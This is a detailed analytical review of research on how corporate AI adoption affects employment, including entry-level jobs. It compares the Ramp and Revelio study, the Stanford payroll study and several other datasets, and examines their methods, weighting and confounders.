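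The study's results on workforce shares avoid this problem, because a share can be zero. At high-intensity adopters, no job category's share of headcount changed significantly at the 5% level. Engineering's share fell by an estimated 0.6 percentage points and customer service's rose by 0.5, but both changes could be due to chance. These firms seem to have grown without much change in their mix of jobs.

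The Ramp and Revelio Labs study also finds no strong correlation between how exposed a type of job is to AI and whether its headcount rose. Engineering and customer service, which are commonly considered highly exposed, both grew. However, the comparison relies on eight imprecise estimates, so it could easily miss a moderate correlation.

Low-intensity adopters had no significant change in headcount in any of these job categories. But customer service's share of their workforce fell by 0.27 percentage points (significant at the 5% level), or about half a job at a firm of 193 people. This could be an early sign of AI replacing support staff at larger firms. It could also be a false positive, since the authors tested more than 30 outcomes for each group.

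### Why cheaper software could lead to hiring across a firm

The Ramp and Revelio Labs study suggests that Information grew because AI has so far been most useful for writing software. Coding agents make it cheaper to write and debug code, build internal tools and produce documentation. At a software company, this lowers the cost of the main product, which raises the return to expanding the whole firm, not just its engineering team.

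Suppose a software company is considering a version of its product for hospitals. It expects $500,000 in revenue, and would have to spend $250,000 on sales and support staff and $300,000 on programming. The project would lose $50,000, so the company doesn't start it. If coding agents reduce the programming cost to $200,000, the project would earn $50,000. The company then starts it and hires the sales and support staff, even though AI hasn't made them more productive. It may also need more programmers if it takes on enough projects that weren't worth doing before.

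This explanation fits the strong result in Information and the growth across many types of job. It would also explain why a construction company gains less, since software is a small part of its costs. But a funding round could produce much the same pattern. The paper doesn't include results by type of job within Information, which could help a little in distinguishing the two explanations, for example by showing whether engineering grew before sales.

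The authors caution against concluding that AI matters only for technology firms. They expect AI to spread more slowly where companies have to redesign their work around it, or where vendors don't yet sell an AI product that suits the industry. They plan to update the sector estimates as more firms adopt AI.

### Converting the percentages into jobs

The paper doesn't convert its estimates into numbers of jobs, but its firm counts and average headcounts allow a rough calculation:

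| | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 26.7 | 193.4 |
| Total employees before adoption | 44,000 | 768,000 |
| Estimated change in headcount | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| Equivalent number of jobs | +4,500 | −4,600 |
| 95% interval, jobs | +2,500 to +6,700 | −28,000 to +20,000 |

Together, the two central estimates imply a net change of about zero jobs across all adopters, with a 95% interval of roughly 24,000 jobs either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from low-intensity adopters, because even a small percentage of their 768,000 employees is a lot of jobs. A 0.6% loss at these firms is enough to offset the whole gain at high-intensity adopters, and the study can't distinguish a loss of that size from zero.

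The 4,500-job figure, like the 10.2%, is an average over the months after adoption. If every high-intensity adopter reached the much less certain 57% gap estimated for month 24, the gain would be about 25,000 jobs.

Both numbers are small compared with ordinary changes in US employment. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. The government also revised its figures for September and October down by a combined 78,000, about 17 times the estimated gain at high-intensity adopters. SIEPR points out that AI could be disrupting some parts of the labour market without visibly affecting aggregate data. Job growth at 1,664 small firms could also occur without showing up in that data.

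### Averages across firms and across workers

The calculation assumes that the percentage effect was the same at every firm within each group. Chen and Roth note that multiplying a log estimate by an average level is valid only under an assumption like this. If the effect varied with firm size, the true number of jobs could be quite different, because the study's average counts each firm equally. The method it uses, from Callaway and Sant'Anna, weights each cohort by its number of firms, not employees.

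Three invented firms show how much this can matter:

| | Headcount without AI | Headcount with AI | Effect, percent | Effect, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 12 | +20% | +2 |
| Firm B | 30 | 33 | +10% | +3 |
| Firm C | 400 | 388 | −3% | −12 |
| All three | 440 | 433 | +9% (average across firms) | −7 |

The average firm has 9% more employees because of AI, yet AI has reduced total employment by seven jobs, or 1.6%. The average across firms shows what typically happens at a firm that adopts AI. The effect on total employment depends on the average across workers, in which firm C counts 40 times as much as firm A.

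In the study's results, the average for all adopters is about 2.5% if each firm counts equally, but almost exactly zero if each employee does, because low-intensity adopters employ about 95% of the workers at these firms. The employee-weighted figure is approximate because it still relies on an average across firms within each group. Rerunning the analysis with each firm weighted by its headcount before adoption would give a better estimate.

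In Ramp's launch letter, Kharazian tells engineers worried about their jobs that AI adopters are hiring engineers "faster, not slower". That describes high-intensity adopters, which employed about 13,000 engineers before adoption. Low-intensity adopters employed far more, about 210,000, and the study found no detectable change in their engineering headcount. The estimated change was −0.4%, with an interval of roughly −5% to +4%.

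The results are evidence against the prediction that firms which spend heavily on AI will quickly shrink. The abstract's claim that they "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss" has much weaker support, because the study can't determine whether adopters as a whole gained or lost jobs. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens warned that evidence of firms replacing freelancers with AI did not describe "aggregate labor market outcomes", and the same caution applies to evidence of firms growing.

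## Entry-level jobs: the study's result and the evidence on young workers

Many predictions about AI and jobs concern entry-level workers, because they often do the routine research, writing and analysis that AI can now handle. Kharazian and colleagues found that over the two years after adoption, entry-level headcount at high-intensity adopters averaged 12.0% above that of comparable firms, against 10.2% for all staff. Entry-level workers' share of staff rose by 1.15 percentage points at these firms but fell at low-intensity adopters, which employ far more people.

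### Opposite shifts at high- and low-intensity adopters

These are the estimates by seniority, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level headcount | +12.0% (+5.6 to +18.7) | −1.7% (−5.1 to +1.8) |
| All other headcount | +7.7% (+2.9 to +12.6) | +0.4% (−2.7 to +3.6) |
| Managers and above | +6.7% (+2.6 to +11.0) | +1.0% (−1.9 to +4.0) |
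| Entry-level share of staff, points | +1.15 (+0.01 to +2.28) | −0.52 (−1.03 to −0.01) |
| Managers' share of staff, points | −1.52 (−2.73 to −0.31) | +0.66 (+0.13 to +1.18) |

The average high-intensity adopter had 9.9 entry-level employees before adoption, so a 12% increase is about 1.2 people. The number of other employees rose by about 1.3 from 16.8, so roughly half of the extra staff were entry-level. In a firm of 29, a shift of 1.15 points in the entry-level share is only a third of a job. At a low-intensity adopter with 193 employees, a shift of 0.52 points is one job.

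Both changes in the entry-level share are barely statistically significant, and because the study tested so many outcomes, either could be a false positive. The evidence for the changes in the managers' share is slightly stronger, but it isn't independent of the entry-level result, because a larger share for one level of seniority leaves less for the others.

Low-intensity adopters had about 397,000 entry-level employees before adoption, 24 times as many as high-intensity adopters. The two changes in the entry-level share almost exactly cancel out if each firm counts equally, but if each employee counts equally, the share across all adopters fell by about 0.4 percentage points. The central estimates are that high-intensity adopters gained about 2,000 entry-level jobs and low-intensity adopters lost about 6,700, though the interval for low-intensity adopters runs from a loss of 20,000 to a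 gain of 7,000. Like the earlier estimates of jobs, these assume the same effect at large and small firms.

The paper presents these results as evidence against the idea that heavy AI users are already cutting junior jobs, which is a fair reading of the high-intensity estimates. It doesn't discuss what the fall in the entry-level share at low-intensity adopters might mean.

### What counts as entry-level

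The study counts a job as entry-level if it falls in the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels. According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, the company averages three scores for each person and converts the result into one of the seven levels. The first score reflects the person's current job, including its title, employer and industry, the second reflects their career so far, and the third reflects their age.

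The lowest level includes accounting interns, trainee software engineers and paralegals. The next includes bookkeepers and junior software testers. Senior tax accountants and most attorneys are on the third level, which the study counts as neither entry-level nor management. The study counts everyone on the top four levels as "managers", including account managers, many of whom don't supervise anyone.

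The study's entry-level jobs cover a much broader group than recent graduates. They make up 50.4% of staff at the average never-adopter and 42.1% at the average adopter. By comparison, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of a large sample of US payroll records. Most people in the study's entry-level jobs are therefore probably older than 25, and they could include a 45-year-old bookkeeper. A rise in entry-level headcount doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for people leaving college.

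Age still somewhat affects the result because it is one of the three scores. If a firm replaced a 50-year-old with a 23-year-old in the same role, Revelio might move the job down a level. The firm's entry-level share would then rise even though it had created no junior job.

### Why headcount is not hiring

In the launch letter, Kharazian writes that "entry-level hiring grew 12%" at high-intensity adopters, but the study measured headcount. Revelio Labs calculates a group's headcount by taking the previous month's headcount, adding the people who joined the group and subtracting those who left. Someone promoted out of an entry-level job counts as having left the entry-level group.

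Suppose a firm has ten entry-level employees and normally hires three a year to replace three who leave. If it ends the year with 11, it may have hired four people, or hired three as usual while only two left. It could even have hired fewer than usual if hardly anyone quit or was promoted. Entry-level headcount rises by 10% in each case, but the number of openings for newcomers differs.

The 12% is also relative to comparison firms, so some of it could come from those firms cutting junior staff. The paper reports only headcount, though it notes that Revelio's data can measure hiring and departures separately. Hiring results would show whether the AI adopters hired more entry-level workers or just kept the ones they had.

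### Whether firms want young people who know AI

Kharazian believes that heavy AI users are looking for people who know how to use AI well, and that it's natural to look for them among students and recent graduates. The evidence in the letter is that hiring managers said something like this while the authors were working on early versions of the paper. The letter doesn't give the number of managers, and the paper doesn't test the explanation.

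Some of the paper's other results give little support to the idea that firms were seeking young people with AI skills. If they were, one might expect junior engineers to become a larger part of the workforce, but their share at high-intensity adopters rose by only 0.015 points, with a standard error of 0.386. The share of staff with a bachelor's degree didn't change significantly either. These estimates are too imprecise to rule the explanation out, and AI skills may matter as much in sales or administration as in engineering.

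Ordinary growth could also explain the result. A firm that expands quickly, for whatever reason, may fill many of its new jobs with junior staff because they cost less and are easier to find. Revelio could help distinguish the two explanations, because it already searches online profiles and job advertisements for mentions of AI tools. If Kharazian is right, new entry-level staff at high-intensity adopters should list AI skills more often than new staff at comparison firms.

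Kharazian advises young people choosing between two similar firms to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow. This advice can hold even if AI didn't cause the growth, since a new employee still benefits from joining a growing firm. But 70% of the study's adopters were low-intensity, and their entry-level headcount did not grow detectably. An applicant would therefore need to know how heavily the firm uses AI, which is hard to tell from outside.

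### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence of falling employment among young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The title, which refers to the birds miners once carried to warn them of gas, suggests that young workers may be the first to feel AI's effects.

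The August 2026 revision works in four steps:

1. Take firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.
2. Match job titles to occupations and sort the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the scores by Eloundou and colleagues.
3. Divide the workers in each group by age.
4. Compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

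Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. For every 100 young workers they started with, the most exposed occupations had about 89 by June 2026. They would have had about 110 if they had grown as fast as the least exposed occupations. The headline figure of 19% is the shortfall from 110 to 89, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared.

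The authors found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses.

The payroll records separate hiring from departures. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because of layoffs.

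The type of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to estimate whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to AI or work alongside it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of conversations that hand over a task was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. This link weakened steadily with age. Working alongside AI was not associated with slower growth, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

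The authors suggest that AI substitutes best for knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a recent graduate can offer. It may be worse at replacing what people learn from years of practice. They call this evidence suggestive, and say that all their results are descriptive and don't establish what AI caused.

### Why the headline figure changed

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave a headline relative decline of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% in its November version. The 19% figure uses a different measure, so the three figures don't form a single trend. On the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in 11 months.

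The earlier figures came from a regression that compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits a firm's young workers equally, such as a bad year for sales. Suppose a company has ten young programmers and ten young warehouse workers. If it cuts both groups to eight, the regression attributes the losses to the firm's general condition. If it cuts only the programmers to eight, the regression shows a relative decline of 20% in the exposed job.

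The authors say they switched because the simpler comparison "requires no modeling choices", but it still requires some, such as where to divide exposed occupations from the rest. The within-firm results had also become less stable. In the first version, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations was 11.7 log points (p = 0.02). The same method applied to the latest data gives a decline of 5.3 log points (p = 0.26), which is not statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimated decline grew slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8 log points, and remains significant.

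Part of the change came from better data processing. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the authors now fill many of the gaps from workers' other records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, they acknowledge that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

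The 19% also includes differences between firms, which the earlier regression removed. If firms with many young programmers did worse over those few years than firms with many young warehouse workers, that would widen the gap even if no firm replaced anyone with AI.

### Interest rates, remote work and timing

The main rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. Early chatbots could also do little of a junior employee's work, so AI is unlikely to have caused a sharp fall in 2022. Lisa Simon, who co-wrote the Ramp and Revelio study, also co-wrote a paper arguing that exposed jobs had deteriorated before ChatGPT.

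In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. They also split occupations into those more and less sensitive to interest rates, and found larger declines in AI-exposed jobs in both halves. In the August revision, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 17.8 percentage points after controlling for interest-rate sensitivity and 17.9 without the control.

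That reply is fairly strong, but its measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies, which had relied on cheap funding.

When the authors compared workers within firms, the decline became notable only in 2024, so they attribute at least part of the earlier fall to causes other than AI. SIEPR considers a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024 on, because both the models and their use had advanced by then. Fortune (2026) reported similar timing from the Stanford team's monthly dashboard, where the decline for young workers in exposed jobs steepened to more than 4% a year after April 2024.

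Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which had disappeared by November 2022. A simple return to normal after the pandemic would not explain the other 17, which came later, as the gap continued to widen well after interest rates had peaked.

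The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9. The smaller number is the better estimate of AI's effect if graduates have struggled in recent years for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect.

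Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which can make it harder to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for the apparent link between AI exposure and a falling junior share of new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll records and found that AI exposure mattered more once they included remote work. One possible reason for the difference is that Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's coding of seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. The Ramp and Revelio study also relies on Revelio's coding, so its entry-level results might differ if workers were grouped by age.

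### Unemployment among recent graduates

SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. One might expect a rise if AI were making first jobs much harder to get, but the increase doesn't show whether graduates did worse than other people or whether AI was responsible.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year because new graduates are looking for work, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

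Researchers found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. These comparisons matter because a weak economy would affect all three groups, while AI should harm new graduates most if it is replacing junior office work.

The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for a job, so it would miss graduates who had given up. Fairlie and Wu added the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader measure didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

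The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, which some executives had predicted for that summer, but it is weaker evidence against a gradual decline. Comparing 2026 with recent years could miss damage that had already built up by 2024 or 2025. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café also counts as employed. The survey's samples of young people are small, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

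### How all three results can hold

The three studies concern different people, jobs and firms:

| | Ramp and Revelio study | Stanford payroll study | Fairlie and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff in junior jobs, at any age | Ages 22 to 25 | Graduates aged 22 to 25 |
| Jobs | All occupations | Exposed and less exposed occupations | Any job or none |
| Firms | 1,664 heavy AI users, with 27 staff on average | ADP clients, mostly larger firms | All employers |
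| Measure | Headcount relative to later adopters | Employment since November 2022 | Unemployment in summer |

An invented town with 1,100 young graduates in its workforce shows how the results can fit together. For simplicity, every entry-level worker in the town is a young graduate, all jobs at heavy AI users are in exposed occupations, and the 12% is actual growth:

| | Before | After | Change |
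|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs at heavy AI users | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| Exposed jobs at other firms | 475 | 417 | −12% |
| All exposed jobs | 500 | 445 | −11% |
| Less exposed jobs | 550 | 605 | +10% |
| Unemployed | 50 | 50 | No change |

Heavy AI users employ 12% more young graduates. Exposed occupations as a whole employ 11% fewer, which is 19% below the level they would have reached by growing 10% like other occupations. Unemployment stays at 4.5% because the 55 graduates who would once have found jobs in those exposed occupations now work elsewhere. Some may earn less or make little use of their degrees, but none of the three measures would record that.

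The example works because heavy AI users have only 5% of the exposed jobs at the start. It doesn't show why the other firms cut back. They might be using AI too, losing business to the heavy AI users, or responding to high interest rates.

The Ramp and Revelio study contains some evidence that agrees with the ADP payroll records. The entry-level share fell at low-intensity adopters, which average 193 employees and are therefore closer in size to ADP's clients than high-intensity adopters are. Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) also found that demand for entry-level roles was 11% lower for every 10 percentage points of AI exposure, after controlling for industry and time. The company's *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports falling demand for exposed roles and faster growth at firms that adopt AI.

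### Where the evidence still conflicts

The studies differ most on what AI does inside a firm. If AI replaces the knowledge that beginners bring, as the Stanford researchers suggest, beginners should make up a smaller share of staff at the firms that use it most. The Ramp and Revelio study found that the entry-level share at these firms rose. Their entry-level engineering headcount was also 6.3% higher than at comparison firms, although the payroll records show a decline for young workers in occupations including software development.

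State-level evidence only weakly supports the Stanford view. In the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states that use it least. States with heavy AI use also tend to have large technology industries, which may have had other reasons to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make the same comparison between firms, because the firms in ADP's data are anonymous.

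Evidence from startups conflicts more directly with the Ramp and Revelio result. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) describes research from Harvard and INSEAD on startups built around AI. Their entry-level hiring was 15% lower than at similar startups without AI, and their workforces were smaller and more senior. The Ramp and Revelio study excludes firms that used AI from the start, though one would expect them to resemble the small, technical firms in its high-intensity group. A company designed around AI may never create the junior posts that an older one already has. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also studied individual firms and found fewer people entering junior roles.

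It is also unclear how far the payroll result applies to the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only 2.2 percentage points for young workers between 2022 and 2024, with an interval that includes zero. The gap in ADP's data over the same period was 13.2 points. A small national gap would be more consistent with Fairlie and Wu's finding than a large one. The Stanford researchers warn against applying the size of their estimate to the whole economy, partly because young workers may have moved to firms outside the sample.

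However, the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. Nearly two-thirds of Ramp's high-intensity adopters are in these sectors. Young people in exposed occupations therefore seem to have lost ground in the same sectors where high-intensity adopters increased their junior staff.

Kharazian and colleagues could count workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations at high-intensity adopters, since Revelio already estimates both age and occupation. If that number rose by as much as entry-level headcount, it would be hard to argue that heavy AI use replaces young workers at these firms. If it fell, the 12% rise would mostly reflect older workers or less exposed jobs, and the conflict with the payroll records would largely disappear.

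## What other ways of identifying AI-adopting firms show

A payment to an AI vendor is one sign that a firm has adopted AI. Other researchers have used job advertisements, statements to investors and survey answers. These methods identify different firms, and the results range from fast employment growth to a clear decline.

### Job advertisements for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the same workforce data as the Ramp study, from Revelio Labs. They looked for firms that had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to bring generative AI into the firm's own work. Their May 2026 revision finds these firms in three steps:

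1. Search 198.8 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". This leaves 603,152.
2. Have a language model read those and keep the ones that recruit someone to put AI to use. This leaves 131,845.
3. Count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one of them.

By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 US firms in the sample had done so. They made up 3.7% of firms but 16% of employment, because they averaged 546 employees while the other firms averaged 108.

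From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and non-adopters. It then fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to non-adopters within six quarters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and kept doing so. A second analysis, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, was timed from each firm's first integrator advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

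The fall in junior employment came from slower hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison implied, while 1.1 fewer left. The paper calls this a drop in hiring of about 80%, but it divides by an average of 5.06 junior hires that seems to cover all firms. Adopters made 29.9 hires a quarter, about half of them junior, so their drop is closer to 27%. The net difference of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to 26 over nine quarters, or about 12% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter, which is reasonably close to the 9% fall.

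The main weakness is that the decline began in early 2023, when only about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had posted an integrator advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and held back hiring in advance. If so, junior employment at later adopters should have been falling before their first advertisement, but the second analysis found no significant change in the eight quarters before it. The 8% figure is the better one to compare with the Ramp result because both are measured from each firm's adoption date.

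Rising interest rates are another possible cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier rate changes, but that test ends in 2021, before the steep increases of 2022. Their method also misses "silent" adoption, where employees use AI without the firm recruiting anyone to introduce it.

### Revelio's AI Labor Market Tracker

Four weeks after the Ramp study, Revelio Labs (2026) launched a monthly tracker that also identifies adopters from integrator advertisements. In the first edition, Revelio Labs reported that adopters' headcount had grown 27% more than non-adopters' since October 2022. The gap was 31% for senior jobs and 6% for junior jobs.

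Revelio describes the results as "broadly similar" to the Ramp study's, which is fair for total headcount but not for seniority. Entry-level jobs grew faster than other jobs at high-intensity adopters in the Ramp study, but much more slowly than senior jobs at the tracker's adopters.

The 27% is also a poor estimate of AI's effect on employment. Revelio acknowledges that adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. The tracker measures growth from October 2022, when few firms had adopted AI, so it includes growth from before adoption. Suppose a company grew from 500 employees in October 2022 to 600 in early 2026 and only then advertised for an integrator. All of its 20% growth would count towards the adopters' total. Firms that advertise many jobs also tend to be growing, so identifying adopters by their job advertisements favours growing firms.

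The tracker shows junior headcount 6% higher at adopters, while Hosseini and Lichtinger find it 8% to 9% lower, although both use the same signal and the same data supplier. The tracker covers more than a year of extra data and includes firms that first advertised for an integrator in late 2025 or 2026. If those firms were growing for other reasons, they would raise the tracker's figures for both junior and senior staff. In both sources, senior jobs grew faster than junior ones at adopters.

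The headline figures in the September 2026 edition don't include the headcount gap. Revelio Labs reported 17% fewer new adopters a month than in July. The shortfall in job advertisements for the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed, narrowed from 40% to 29%. This 11-point change in two months is larger than the 8.6-point change over the year to July, so small monthly movements in the tracker probably mean little.

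### Why the Ramp study found a different result for junior jobs

The Ramp study and Hosseini and Lichtinger both count Revelio's two lowest seniority levels as junior, so the definition can't explain the difference. They differ in most other ways:

| | Ramp study, high-intensity adopters | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption signal | High AI spending per employee | Advertisement for an AI integrator |
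| Average headcount of adopters | 27 | 546 |
| Comparison firms | Firms that adopt later | Firms that don't advertise for an integrator |
| End of data | February 2026 | March 2025 |
| Junior headcount | +12% | −8% to −9% |

The comparison group matters little here. When Kharazian and colleagues compared high-intensity adopters with never-adopters instead, entry-level headcount was still 11.5% higher.

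Firm size probably matters more. Hosseini and Lichtinger include only firms where at least 20 people started new jobs between January 2021 and March 2025, and many firms with 27 employees would fall short. A small firm that met this threshold could buy coding agents for its programmers without advertising for an integrator, and it would then count as a non-adopter. Using job advertisements to identify adopters also tends to favour large employers. Hiring Lab found that almost 6% of all firms had posted at least one job mentioning AI by the end of 2025, compared with half of the 1% of firms with the most postings.

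The low-intensity adopters in Ramp's data, which are larger, look more like the firms in the other two sources. Compared with never-adopters, they had 4.4% higher entry-level headcount and 7.5% higher headcount in other jobs, so entry-level jobs lagged, as in the tracker. Compared with later adopters, neither headcount changed significantly. The rise in the entry-level share so far seems specific to small firms that spend heavily on AI.

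The way a study identifies adopters may also affect its results. A firm that hires someone to redesign its work around AI may be more intent on automating tasks than one that buys tools for its existing staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found some evidence of this in the text of job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, relative to other firms' advertisements. This decline was only marginally significant, and there was no similar decline for senior jobs.

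Applying both signals to the same firms would help distinguish these explanations. Revelio has the job advertisements, and its link to Ramp's data shows which firms spent heavily on AI. If junior headcount fell at heavy spenders that also advertised for an integrator, and rose at the other heavy spenders, how a firm uses AI would matter more than how much it spends.

### Spending on freelancers

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens also used Ramp's payment records, but grouped firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. Stevens took firms that paid online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, and divided them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces. If AI was replacing freelancers, the most reliant group should have cut its marketplace spending the most and bought the most AI.

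By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending going to freelance marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant one, and the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens's estimate of three cents of AI spending per dollar cut from freelance spending is for the most reliant group. The figure for the second most reliant group is 30 cents. The three-cent figure is approximate, since 0.8 ÷ 15 is about five cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving the paper also reports implies four or five.

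Even five cents probably understates the cost of replacing a freelancer. The study counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would miss payments for another company's image generator that replaced a freelance designer. It also leaves out the time employees spend doing the freelancer's work with AI.

The most serious weakness is that some of the fall would probably have happened without AI. A firm might have been in the most reliant group because it had a large freelance project in spring 2022, and its spending would have dropped when the project ended. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT came out.

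Headcount data would miss most of this substitution, because a freelancer's online profile usually lists self-employment rather than each client. Suppose a firm has 20 employees and uses freelancers who do the work of three full-time people. It replaces the freelancers with AI and hires one employee to run the system. Its headcount rises 5%, from 20 to 21, but the human work it pays for falls 9%, from the equivalent of 23 full-time jobs to 21.

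The hidden loss is probably small for most firms. In Stevens's data, freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% by the third quarter of 2025. A decline of that size is unlikely to offset a 10% rise in headcount at the typical high-intensity adopter, but the loss could offset it at firms that had relied heavily on freelancers.

### Earnings calls

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched 340,361 transcripts of listed companies' quarterly earnings calls with investors, from more than 90 countries, for signs that a company was using AI. They used a language model to separate actual use from general talk about AI, and its answers matched their own labels for 87% of 500 test sentences. They count a company as an adopter once its calls in two consecutive quarters describe actual AI use.

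Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 adopters with non-adopters from the same sector that had similar size, profits, debt and past growth. Matching on past growth addresses one problem with the Ramp study's comparison, in which adopters had already been growing faster than never-adopters.

After ChatGPT's release, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched firms, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.3 points. Over three years, this would leave an adopter with about 2% fewer employees than its match. Revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points a year faster, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Rice and Guerrini interpret the two results together as an early sign of AI replacing labour.

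The 0.7 points is the gap in employment growth between adopters and matched firms after ChatGPT, not the change in that gap. Adopters were already growing 0.3 points more slowly before ChatGPT, though that difference was not statistically significant. The estimated gap therefore widened by about 0.35 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 if the estimates for the two periods are independent. The study's evidence that adopters grew more slowly is stronger than its evidence that generative AI was the cause.

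The slowdown was largest in the middle third of adopters by total assets, at 1.9 points a year. The smallest and largest thirds had no significant change. Even the smallest adopters are listed companies, so they have little in common with the startups in Ramp's high-intensity group.

Talking about AI is also an imperfect sign of using it. Executives who plan to cut costs have a reason to mention AI to investors at about the same time, and Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that matching can't remove the effect of such plans. The transcripts contain no information on seniority, so the study has no result for junior jobs.

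### Surveys linked to employment records

A Danish study by Bonin and colleagues conflicts most clearly with the Ramp result. They used an official survey to find firms that first used AI in 2023, then followed them in monthly payroll records. Two years later, employment at adopters had fallen about 6% further below its projected path than employment at non-adopters. By late 2025 the gap was 11%.

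The whole decline in employment came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, where employment was about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed close to trend. As in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, reduced hiring caused the decline. Across all adopters, employment was about 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others, and it fell more sharply among young graduates.

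A firm can grow and still fall below its projected path. If a firm grew 10% a year in 2021 and 2022, the projection for the next three years is growth of 33%. If it grew 5% a year instead, it would end up 13% below its path while employing 16% more people. Firms that have just grown quickly often slow down, so if more adopters than non-adopters had just grown quickly, a gap could open between the two groups even if AI had no effect.

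The survey doesn't separate heavy users from light ones, and most of its adopters may be closer to Ramp's low-intensity group. That would explain the lack of growth but not a 15% shortfall, because the Ramp study's interval for low-intensity adopters only goes down to −3.7%. Differences between the two countries may account for some of the rest, since many of Ramp's adopters are funded by venture capital and obliged to expand.

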